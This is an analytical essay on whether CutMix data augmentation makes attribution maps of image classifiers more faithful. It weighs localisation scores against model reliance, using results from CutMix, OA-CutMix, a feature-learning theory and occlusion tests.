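# CutMix and attribution quality: whether training for localisable features makes explanations of image classifiers more accurate

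## Attribution maps and the claim that CutMix improves them

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input image by its contribution to the model's output for a class. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a locomotive on its track "locomotive", and the map for that class is brightest on the rails and nearly dark on the engine. The map is accurate if the network learned to recognise locomotives by their tracks, which can happen because the two so often appear together. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show that a map can look strange either because the network relies on unexpected features or because the map misrepresents the network, and there is no ground truth for telling which.

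CutMix (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a method for training image classifiers that pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the two class labels in proportion to area. Yun and colleagues said that it trains classifiers with "localizable features". A localisable feature is evidence for a class that sits in an identifiable region of the image and that a network can recognise from that region. Whether CutMix also improves heatmaps of the network depends largely on what counts as a better heatmap, though it seems natural to expect an improvement if CutMix gives the network more such features.

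### From pixels to a class score

Most of the classifiers at issue are convolutional networks. Such a network passes the image through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of *feature maps*. These are grids of numbers, one grid per learned pattern, in which a high number marks a place where the pattern occurs. The grids get coarser with depth, and in the last convolutional layer they may have only 14 by 14 cells. From that layer the network goes on to compute one number per class, the class score or *logit*. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

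$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Only the gaps between the logits matter, so logits of 104, 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

Training needs a target for these probabilities. For an ordinary photograph the target is a *one-hot label*, a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how far the network falls short of it:

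$$L = -\sum_c t_c \log P_c$$

where $t_c$ is the label's entry for class $c$. A one-hot label removes every term but one, which leaves minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. In the example that is about 0.14 if the first class is the right one and about 2.1 if the second is. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down over many images. CutMix keeps the formula and changes what goes into it, since the label of a spliced image usually has two non-zero entries. The natural comparison is with an *ordinary model*, meaning the same network trained without mixing images or labels.

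### How six methods compute a map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a very simple last stage. Such a network averages each of its final feature maps into a single number, and each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at grid cell $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. The attribution map is then

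$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Summing $M_c$ over all cells gives the logit $S_c$, apart from a constant factor for the averaging and a bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. CAM therefore divides the class score exactly among the grid cells. The division is no longer exact when the grid is stretched over the photograph, because each cell draws on a different patch of the image from the small square it covers. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that CAM has no strict guarantee even on ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks.

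Many networks lack the simple last stage that CAM needs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients so that it can work without that stage. For each feature map, it computes how fast the class's logit would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly, then uses the average of these rates in place of CAM's weight $w_k^c$. It adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero to keep only evidence for the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

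Both methods produce coarse blobs. Other methods score individual pixels, and the simplest takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel. The resulting maps look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

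Averaging does nothing for a feature that has already pushed the output as high as it will go. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a one-input network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output owes everything to that input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, for images typically an all-black one, and accumulates gradients along the straight line to the real image $x$:

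$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $i$ picks out one input value. In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The same bookkeeping holds for real networks: the scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

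Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. The method modifies the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. Convolutional networks contain many rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient calculation blocks the backward signal at any unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is itself negative. The resulting images are crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues note that they are no longer true gradients.

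Schulz and colleagues measure something else again, the amount of information that each place supplies. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution (IBA), replaces each value $R$ in a middle layer of the trained network with

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as the feature, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all signal). In the version that treats one image at a time, an optimiser looks for values of $\lambda$ that let through as little information as possible while the classification stays right. The map shows, in bits, how much still gets through at each place. Where it shows zero, the network can manage without the region. That is weaker than it sounds, because the network may still make use of the region when nobody adds noise, as Schulz and colleagues point out.

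In *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Won, Bae and Kim (2023) applied all of these methods except CAM to networks trained with CutMix. The methods compute different quantities, so a change in training could well improve one method's maps and worsen another's.

### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

*Reliance* is how much the model's output would change if someone removed or altered a feature of the image. If painting over the rails in the locomotive photograph makes the "locomotive" score drop sharply, while painting over the engine barely changes it, the network relies on the rails. *Faithfulness* is how well an attribution map matches the model's reliance, so a map of this prediction that is bright on the rails is more faithful than one that is bright on the engine. *Plausibility* is how well a map matches what a person expects, such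 as a box drawn around the object, so the engine map is more plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is harmful to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. They write about language-processing software, but little of their argument depends on that. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is false but convinces the judge. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that human labels cannot measure faithfulness, because they reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do. A box drawn around a locomotive is such a label.

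Their definition of faithfulness, that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, is broader than the one above. Reliance is the part of this that we can test by changing the image. They also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. We need a graded measure anyway to test whether CutMix improves maps.

The difference between the two standards matters in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on further pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy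 on a more balanced test set was 90%. This result is some evidence that the maps were right. Checking the maps against a box around each person would not have revealed the problem, because the face and hair lie inside the box.

### The argument in three steps

A classifier can often recognise an object from a small, distinctive part, such as an animal's head, and Yun and colleagues wanted to discourage this. When a pasted patch covers part of a dog, the network has to recognise the dog from what remains and the patch's contents from a fragment. They expected this to make classifiers use a broader set of cues, and so to help with *weakly supervised object localisation*, which means finding an object's position with a classifier trained only on class labels. Extending this argument to explanations requires one further premise.

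1. CutMix makes a model rely on more of the object.
2. The attribution maps of such a model fall more on the object.
3. A map that falls on the object reports the model's reliance more truly.

Conclusion: CutMix improves attribution quality.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Yun and colleagues measured localisation and did not claim faithfulness. They come closest in a figure showing the CAMs that an ordinary ResNet-50 produces for an image spliced from a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle. They present it as a check that CutMix teaches recognition from partial views, and this check assumes that CAM is accurate.

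Still, the third step is an easy mistake to make. Zhou and colleagues had already used "localizable" in 2015 for features that let a classifier find objects, and in the same paper they describe a CAM as showing the regions that the network uses. Won and colleagues observe that earlier studies of image mixing took localisation scores as a sign that the model focuses on the object. But Mucsányi and colleagues, who include Seong Joon Oh, one of the inventors of CutMix, argue in their textbook that the method with the *lower* localisation score may explain a model better, because the model may have used something outside the object.

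The first step concerns only the network, and researchers can test it without any map by covering parts of images. It is also vague, because "more of the object" would still be true of a network that used more of the locomotive but relied on the rails as heavily as before.

The second step depends on the attribution method as well as the network. People commonly apply attribution methods to a finished network without regard to how it was trained. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this practice in *How to Probe*. They kept most of a network frozen, trained only its final classification layer with a different loss, and got markedly different maps. So it would not be surprising if CutMix also changed the maps, but we can't infer from this result whether it would make them better or worse.

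The third step has some support from Sundararajan and colleagues, who grant that for most objects one would expect the pixels on the object to matter most. If so, a map that highlights areas far from the object is more often wrong than right. But they also give a counterexample, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients highlights some of the leaf as well. The leaf may have contributed to the network's prediction. If it did, a map confined to the butterfly would score higher against a bounding box but be less faithful to the network.

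Even if the first two steps always hold, a higher localisation score doesn't show that the maps have become more accurate. If a perfectly faithful attribution method is applied to an ordinary model that relies on the rails, and then to a CutMix-trained counterpart that relies on the engine, its map will show the rails for the first model and the engine for the second. The score rises because the network has changed, although both maps are equally accurate.

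## How CutMix mixes two images and their labels

CutMix changes the training images only. At test time the network receives whole photographs as usual. Training goes through the images in small batches, and Yun and colleagues pair each image in a batch with another by shuffling a copy of the batch. Call the two images $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their one-hot labels $y_A$ and $y_B$. A binary mask $M$, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image, settles which pixels come from which:

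$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B$$

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the spliced image $\tilde{x}$ shows A where the mask is 1 and B where it is 0. The number $\lambda$ is A's share of the label.

### Drawing the patch

The zeros in the mask form a rectangle. To get its size, CutMix first draws $\lambda$ from the Beta(1, 1) distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the rectangle's sides are

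$$r_w = W\sqrt{1-\lambda}, \qquad r_h = H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$$

Its area is then a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out $W$ and $H$ here, which would shrink every patch to a pixel or so, but the equations in the main text have them.) The centre of the rectangle can fall anywhere in the image with equal probability. If it falls near an edge, part of the rectangle sticks out. CutMix clips that part off, rounds the corners to whole pixels and recomputes $\lambda$ from what is left:

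$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{(x_2-x_1)(y_2-y_1)}{WH}$$

where $x_1, x_2$ are the patch's left and right edges and $y_1, y_2$ its top and bottom edges.

Suppose A is a photograph of a dog and B is one of a cat, both 224 by 224 pixels, and we draw $\lambda = 0.64$ and a centre at (30, 112). Each side of the rectangle is $224\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 134.4$ pixels. The rectangle would run horizontally from −37.2 to 97.2, but after clipping and rounding it runs from 0 to 97. It runs vertically from 44.8 to 179.2, which rounds to 45 to 179. The patch is 97 by 134 pixels and covers 12,998 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 26%. The label is therefore about 0.74 dog and 0.26 cat, instead of the 0.64 and 0.36 implied by the original $\lambda$.

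If the rectangle's side is a fraction $s$ of the image's side, clipping reduces its width and height by $s^2/4$ each on average, so the expected area of the patch is $(s - s^2/4)^2$. Averaged over all values of $\lambda$, this is about 0.32, compared with 0.5 without clipping. Image A usually keeps well over half of the picture and of the label.

The patch also occupies the same position in A as it did in B. In the example, the mixed image contains the left side of the cat photograph, whether or not the cat is there.

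### What the mixed label does to the loss

For a spliced image the cross-entropy loss has two terms:

$$L = -\lambda \log P_A - (1-\lambda)\log P_B$$

The quantity $-\log P_A$ is the loss for this image under the label "dog" alone, and $-\log P_B$ is the loss under "cat" alone. So the CutMix loss is the sum of these two cross-entropies, with the same weights as the mixed label. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives this form for image-mixing methods in general.

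The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the label's entries. If the network gives 0.74 to the dog and 0.26 to the cat, as the label does, the loss is about 0.57. If it gives 0.90 to the dog and 0.05 to the cat, the loss rises to about 0.85, even though the dog photograph fills most of the frame. *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope of such a loss with respect to each class's logit is the class's probability minus its entry in the label. Training therefore pushes the cat's logit up on this image while the probability for "cat" is below 0.26.

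### Cutout, Mixup and the 2019 results

CutMix combines two older methods. Cutout erases a square from the training image and leaves the label alone. Mixup superimposes two whole images, like a double exposure:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, x_A + (1-\lambda)\, x_B$$

Mixup mixes labels by the same formula as CutMix. The equations differ only in that CutMix has a mask where Mixup has the number $\lambda$. In *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use this distinction to divide the field into descendants of Mixup, which mix images globally, and descendants of CutMix, which mix them locally.

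Yun and colleagues objected that Cutout wastes training data. In their ImageNet comparison, the square they erased covered a quarter of the image. Mixup uses every pixel, but they objected that its images are unnatural and ambiguous at every point. A CutMix image has an odd seam, but away from the seam each region looks like an ordinary photograph.

The comparison used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The measure is top-1 error, the share of validation photographs for which the network's most probable class is wrong.

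| Training of ResNet-50 | What the network sees | Label | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A | all A | 23.68% |
| Cutout | A with a square erased | all A | 22.93% |
| Mixup | A and B superimposed | A and B by blending ratio | 22.58% |
| CutMix | A with a patch of B | A and B by area | 21.40% |

All four networks trained for 300 passes through the data, and Yun and colleagues reported the best score each one reached during training. This inflates every method's score somewhat, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the scores themselves. CutMix also reduced the error of a deeper network, ResNet-101, from 21.87% to 20.17%. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories, it reduced a strong network's error from 16.45% to 14.47%.

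The mixing ratio in the label contributes to this. When Yun and colleagues gave each image half of the label regardless of its area, the CIFAR-100 error rose to 15.17%, and using only the label of the larger part raised it further. Labels weighted by area evidently give the network useful information about how much of each image is present.

### How people use CutMix now

CutMix has become a standard part of training, usually alongside other techniques. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list eight training recipes from timm, a widely used library of image models. Seven include CutMix, and all eight include Mixup. Both are also commonly used to train *vision transformers*, networks that split an image into tiles and combine information across them. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) follows what it calls the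 standard protocol for these networks and picks Mixup or CutMix for each batch with equal probability. *Masked Swingers* (2026) does the same when fine-tuning a network pretrained without labels. Both recipes add random erasing, which resembles Cutout, and label smoothing, which moves a little of the label's weight from the true class to all the others.

If a downloaded network trained with CutMix produces different heatmaps from an ordinary model, any part of its training recipe may be the cause. A fair test requires training both networks in the same way except for CutMix.

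The benefit to accuracy also depends on the network and the length of training. Bassam and colleagues trained four small vision transformers on ImageNet for 110 passes, with three runs per setting. Compared with augmentations that alter one image at a time, CutMix lowered the smallest network's accuracy from 77.94% to 76.13% and raised the largest one's from 80.28% to 81.23%. The second smallest network's accuracy fell by 0.3 points. With 320 passes, Mixup and CutMix combined beat the single-image augmentations by 0.6 points on that second network, but still did worse on the smallest. Small networks may lack the capacity or the training time to benefit from harder images. Yun and colleagues had already noticed that CutMix, like Mixup and Cutout, needs longer training.

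CutMix is also a core part of recent methods for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, when only some of the training images have labels. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) isolated its effect by training six networks on street scenes with and without it. Segmentation accuracy improved in only three networks, but five became better at marking their own mistakes as uncertain. A change in training can therefore alter a model's confidence without changing its answers much.

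### Label weight for background

Area is a rough guide to how much of an object is visible. If the cat in the worked example sat on the right of its photograph, the patch would show a strip of carpet, but the label would still be 26% cat.

As early as 2020, *ResizeMix* called this problem label misallocation. It describes a dilemma in which cutting the patch from the most eye-catching part of B makes the label more accurate but the training images less varied. This fits a result from Yun and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 error rose from 14.47% to 15.95% when they placed patches near the centre of the image, where objects tend to be. ResizeMix avoids the dilemma by shrinking the whole of image B and pasting it in. In the comparison by Bassam and colleagues, it beat CutMix on all four networks, by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

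Other methods leave the spliced image alone and correct the label. *Patch-Mix Transformer for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes TransMix as reweighting the label with the network's own attention map. According to Jin and colleagues, SnapMix uses class activation maps instead. Both methods depend on a heatmap to find the object, which is awkward when the question is whether heatmaps are accurate. If the map highlighted the rails, for example, the method would give label weight to the rails.

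### OA-CutMix

Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, use outlines of the objects instead. Before training, they run SAM3, a model that segments objects named in a text prompt, on every training image, with the class name and a broader category as the prompt. They keep all detections that score at least 0.5. If there are none, they lower the threshold to the highest score available, but not below 0.01. On ImageNet, 80.9% of images have a detection at the 0.5 threshold, and 1.6% have none at all. They then crop and flip each outline in the same way as its image.

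The splicing is exactly that of CutMix. Only the weight in the label changes, to

$$\lambda_{\text{oa}} = \frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ measure how much of each object is visible after splicing. In the absolute version they are counts of object pixels. In the relative version each count is divided by the object's full size in its own image. Say the dog covers 20,000 pixels, of which the patch hides 5,000, and the patch shows 5,000 of the cat's 10,000 pixels. The absolute version gives the dog 15,000 / 20,000 = 0.75 of the label. The relative version compares three quarters of a dog with half a cat and gives the dog 0.6. If the patch contains only carpet, both give the dog everything.

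Nauen and colleagues used these weights to measure the error in area labels. On ImageNet, area labels differ from the visible-object share by 21.5 percentage points on average. The correlation between the two is 0.587, so area accounts for only about a third of the variation in the visible-object share (0.587² ≈ 0.34). Area labels give too much weight to small patches and to what remains of the other image around large ones, as one would expect if most objects are near the middle of the picture.

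In the worst cases, a class gets label weight even though none of its object is visible. Nauen and colleagues call these *ghost labels* and find them in 17% of spliced images. In 13.3% of images, the patch contains no part of B's object, but B still gets 15.3% of the label on average. In 3.7%, the patch completely covers A's object, but A keeps 45.4% of the label. The rate rises to 33% for the smallest fifth of objects.

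Object area is also only a proxy for evidence. As Bassam and colleagues note, a small region may contain the part that identifies the object. OA-CutMix gives the same weight to a patch showing a cat's face as to one showing an equal area of its flank. The 21.5 points are therefore the difference between two approximations, though the ghost labels are clearly wrong wherever SAM3 has found the whole object.

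Nauen and colleagues then trained two ResNets and two DeiT vision transformers from scratch on three datasets: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a 200-class portion of ImageNet. The relative version did better than CutMix in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Mean accuracy rose from 74.02% to 75.92% for the transformers and from 75.27% to 76.28% for the ResNets. On TinyImageNet, the larger transformer rose from 58.86% to 64.94%, while the smaller ResNet gained only 0.06 points. PuzzleMix, which chooses image regions by their importance to the network, came within 0.05 points of OA-CutMix on the ResNets, but its mixing step took about 300 times as long.

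They also fine-tuned pretrained networks to classify aircraft, cars and birds. The reported gain over CutMix averages more than 11 points, most of which is hard to believe. On birds, the plain ResNet-50 reached only 9.44% and the CutMix one 49.62%, while Mixup reached 83.00%, so some of the baseline runs probably failed. The transformer results look more reliable, with gains of 1.5 to 2.8 points for the relative version. The best OA-CutMix average is only 0.4 points higher than the average for Mixup and CutMix combined.

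Accuracy improved most on images with small objects, where the area labels were most wrong, which supports the view that the gain came from correcting the labels. But Nauen and colleagues also tried the method with outlines shuffled between images of different classes, so that a cat photograph might be paired with the outline of a teapot. On TinyImageNet, the larger transformer still reached 62.50% with the relative version, keeping more than half of its gain over CutMix. A shuffled outline carries some information, since it also tends to lie near the middle of the frame, but much of this improvement did not require knowing where the object in the particular image was.

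### A hypothesis about background

Area labels might reward a model for using background. This is a hypothesis, and none of the accuracy results above tests it.

Suppose image B is a photograph of a locomotive, and the patch cut from it contains only rails. The mixed label still assigns, say, 0.15 to "locomotive", even though no locomotive is visible. By the slope given earlier, training pushes the locomotive logit up until its probability reaches 0.15, and only the rails could distinguish this image from one with a patch of another class. A network that treats rails as a sign of locomotives will therefore have a lower loss here than one that recognises only the engine. Such labels would then teach the network to use a cue that a good localiser should ignore.

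There are several reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Ghost labels are common, but most carry little weight. Multiplying their rates by their average weights gives just under 4% of all label weight. Ordinary training has the problem too, because a random crop can miss the object while the label stays at 100%. CutMix also counteracts the effect by pasting pieces of locomotives into gardens and kitchens, where there are no rails, and still giving them some locomotive label weight. This should weaken the tie between an object and its usual surroundings.

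*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) provides a little evidence on the net result. It reports tests on images that show only the background. Adding CutMix to a training method called MoCo v2 raised accuracy on two such test sets from 31.29% to 32.47% and from 44.91% to 47.99%. Adding it to a second method, BYOL, raised both by about 3 points. The paper also measures how much accuracy drops when an object is moved from a background typical of its class to a random one. CutMix increased that drop from 20.6 to 22.4 points with MoCo v2, and by 2 points with BYOL. Mixup reduced it slightly with MoCo v2.

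All four background-only scores changed in the predicted direction. But MoCo v2 and BYOL learn their features without class labels, so area-weighted class labels cannot have caused the change in those features. The splicing itself may have caused it. Comparing CutMix with OA-CutMix is a cleaner test for ordinary classifiers, because the two methods use the same spliced images and differ only in the labels. If area labels reward the use of background, a network trained with CutMix should score higher on background-only images than the same network trained with OA-CutMix.

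## Whether CutMix makes a classifier rely on more of the object

The first step of the argument is that CutMix makes a model rely on more of the object because it teaches localisable features. This leaves open more than the question of background, because "localisable features" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

### Three meanings of "localisable features"

Having "localisable features" could mean that the network uses more parts of the object. Yun and colleagues stated this as their aim, and wanted a person's leg, for example, to count as evidence as well as the head. It could also mean that the network recognises a part wherever it appears, such as a locomotive's chimney in a patch pasted into a photo of a kitchen, or that the network ignores the background.

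A network can have the first property without the third. Suppose an ordinary model computes its locomotive logit by adding 3 points for rails and 3 for a chimney, while a CutMix-trained model adds 3 points for rails and 1 each for the chimney, the wheels and the cab. Both give an intact photograph 6 points. Covering the chimney lowers the ordinary model's logit by 3 points and the CutMix model's by only 1, so the CutMix model spreads its reliance over more of the object. But covering the rails lowers either model's logit by 3 points, and both give 3 points to an empty track. Recognising parts in any setting doesn't reduce this reliance on rails, since a network may recognise rails in any setting just as well.

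### A theory of which features a network learns

The main theoretical argument that CutMix teaches a network more cues comes from *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, by Junsoo Oh and Chulhee Yun (2024), who are not the Oh and Yun who worked on CutMix itself. They replace photographs with simplified data. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and consists of $P$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch holds a *feature*, a fixed pattern tied to the label, as a cat's face or tail is tied to "cat". Each label has common, rare and extremely rare features, and this patch holds just one of them. Another patch holds strong random noise and a faint trace of a common feature, which is equally likely to belong to either label. The remaining patches hold weaker noise.

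The network has one filter per label, $w_1$ and $w_{-1}$, and adds up their responses to all the patches:

$$f(X) = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\left[\phi(\langle w_1, x^{(p)}\rangle) - \phi(\langle w_{-1}, x^{(p)}\rangle)\right]$$

Here $x^{(p)}$ is patch $p$, and the angle brackets measure how well it matches a filter. The function $\phi$ is a smoothed variant of the rectified linear unit that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. A positive output predicts the label +1.

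Such a network can fit its training data by learning the features or by memorising the noise in each example. It learns a feature faster if more examples contain it, and memorises noise faster if the noise is stronger. Oh and Yun set the conditions so that common features come first, followed by strong noise, rare features, weak noise and finally extremely rare features.

In ordinary training, the network learns the common features and then memorises the strong noise in the examples that lack them. Its loss on those examples is then small, so further training does little to teach it their features. Cutout blanks out patches at random, which removes the strong noise from some copies of each example. The network can learn the rare features from these copies. It still misses the extremely rare ones, because there are too many patches of weak noise to blank out at once.

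Let $r$ be the share of examples with a rare feature and $e$ the share with an extremely rare one. For large $d$, and with high probability, the results are as follows:

| Training | Features learned | Test accuracy | If $r$ = 15% and $e$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | common | $1 - (r+e)/2$ | 90% |
| Cutout | common, rare | $1 - e/2$ | 97.5% |
| CutMix | all | almost 1 | almost 100% |

The formulas contain halves because a network that hasn't learned an example's feature does no better than guessing. The last column applies the formulas to the frequencies in one of Oh and Yun's simulations, where each of the three methods learned the same features as in the theorems.

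Unlike Cutout, CutMix swaps a random set of patches between two examples and weights the labels by the number of patches from each. Suppose two examples with opposite labels have eight patches each, and CutMix moves two patches from one to the other. The mixed label is 75% to 25%, whichever two it moves. If one patch supplied all the evidence for an example, the network's output would depend heavily on where that patch ended up, while the label would not. Oh and Yun prove that the loss is lowest when all patches from examples with the same label contribute equally, and that training gets close to this minimum. A patch with an extremely rare feature must then contribute as much as any other, so the network has to learn the feature. They believe this benefit arises late in training, which would fit the earlier observation that CutMix needs long training runs.

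### Equal contributions from noise

The noise patches must also contribute equally, so with eight patches, the feature supplies only one eighth of the network's output on a training example and the noise supplies the rest. Oh and Yun acknowledge that CutMix memorises noise and that this could hurt performance in practice. But a new example lacks the memorised noise, and its own noise barely matches the filters, so the feature determines the prediction. In this theory, CutMix makes the network depend on irrelevant regions in its training images, but hardly at all on those in new images.

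This is reassuring only if the irrelevant regions are random. Rails often appear with locomotives, so they would count as a feature in this model, and a network trained with CutMix would learn them as thoroughly as the engine. It might also learn rare background cues that ordinary training misses. The theory also assumes that each example contains only one feature, so it can explain why a network would learn to recognise cats by their tails as well as their faces, but not whether it would use both when both are visible.

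Oh and Yun looked for similar effects in real networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, and examined its mistakes on the rest of the training images. They used a published score of each image's regularity, with low values for images that are hard to classify. Misclassified images scored 0.687 on average after ordinary training, 0.679 after Cutout and 0.670 after CutMix. This order matches the theory, but the differences are small, and any classifier that made fewer mistakes would probably be left with harder ones.

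Oh and Yun also checked more directly whether patches contribute equally. They spliced cat and dog images together in fixed proportions, 500,000 times for each proportion, and recorded the dog logit minus the cat logit. Extreme values were less common for the network trained with CutMix, as one would expect if no single patch dominated. But this network had also trained on mixed labels, which discourage extreme outputs anyway.

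### Covered and spliced photographs

Yun and colleagues tested behaviour directly in 2019 by covering parts of ImageNet photographs. In one test they blanked out a square in the centre, and in the other everything except the square. They varied the square's width from zero to the full 224 pixels. Networks trained with CutMix or Cutout made far fewer errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 in both tests, while Mixup helped only slightly. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although its training images contained no blanked-out regions.

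Objects tend to lie near the centre of an image, so a network that still works when the centre is covered may be using the object's outer parts or the background. Covering the border is a more informative test of whether the network uses the object, because it removes most of the background. The two results are good evidence that a CutMix network can classify images with parts covered, but they don't show what it uses when it has the whole image. In the toy example, the CutMix model keeps 5 of its 6 points with the chimney covered, but 3 of those 5 come from the rails. This robustness to occlusion also makes it harder to score attribution maps by deleting parts of an image.

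Blank squares are an unnatural kind of occlusion, but this may not matter much for comparing models. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (2024) tested several models, including some trained with CutMix, on real occlusion and five artificial kinds. The type of occlusion had no meaningful effect on how the models ranked.

Yun and colleagues also tested something closer to the second meaning, recognising a part wherever it appears. They mixed pairs of validation images and counted how often a network predicted neither of the two classes. CutMix and Mixup both reduced these errors, while Cutout made almost no difference. The CutMix network also improved on images blended as in Mixup, although it had not been trained on them. However, a network passes this test by predicting either class, so it could pass by recognising only the larger part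 of the mixed image.

### Transfer to object detection

An object detector has to draw a box around each object and name it. Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet in different ways, then built two kinds of detector on them, Faster R-CNN and SSD. They fine-tuned the detectors on Pascal VOC, a dataset with boxes drawn by people. They also built a captioning system on the classifiers. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards correct classes with well-placed boxes, and captions by BLEU-1, which measures word overlap with captions written by people.

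| Classifier training | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Mixup | 73.9 | 76.6 | 61.6 |
| Cutout | 75.0 | 76.8 | 63.0 |
| CutMix | 76.7 | 77.6 | 64.2 |

Mixup and Cutout both improved ImageNet accuracy, but they lowered the Faster R-CNN score and barely changed the SSD score. The gains from CutMix are therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of better classification. Yun and colleagues attribute these gains to the network's greater ability to localise objects, which seems plausible.

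However, transfer measures what a detector can extract from the features after further training on bounding boxes. Fine-tuning alters the features, and new layers replace the one that computed the class logits. The original classifier might have represented a locomotive's wheels in detail but given them almost no weight in the locomotive logit. A detector can also benefit from background, since rails help locate a locomotive. So the results support the view that CutMix features contain more information about position, but provide little evidence about what the classifier relied on.

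### Inside the network

In *FMix*, Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) studied how mixing images changes what networks learn. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR-10 images that were either ordinary or mixed with Mixup or CutMix. They then estimated how much information the codes carried about the real test images. The estimate was 78.05 for ordinary training, 70.38 for Mixup and 83.17 for CutMix. Harris and colleagues conclude that Mixup distorts what a network learns and CutMix does not. They argue that an individual feature in a convolutional network usually draws on only one of the two images in a CutMix splice, whereas in a Mixup image the two overlap everywhere.

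This fits the idea that CutMix lets a network learn local parts undisturbed. But the autoencoders never saw a class label, and Harris and colleagues did not expect their codes to correspond directly to a classifier's features. They therefore also analysed classifiers, summing the values in the Grad-CAM map for each CIFAR-10 test image and averaging the sums. Over five training runs, the average was 146 for the ordinary model, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix, with a spread of 3 to 6. The researchers took the high Mixup figure to mean that more of the network's features contribute to its decisions.

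On the same reading, fewer features contribute in a CutMix network than in an ordinary one, the opposite of what the first step would lead us to expect. I would not put much weight on this, because the measure depends on an attribution method.

 A sum also can't distinguish a small bright map from a large faint one, or show whether the heat lies on the object.

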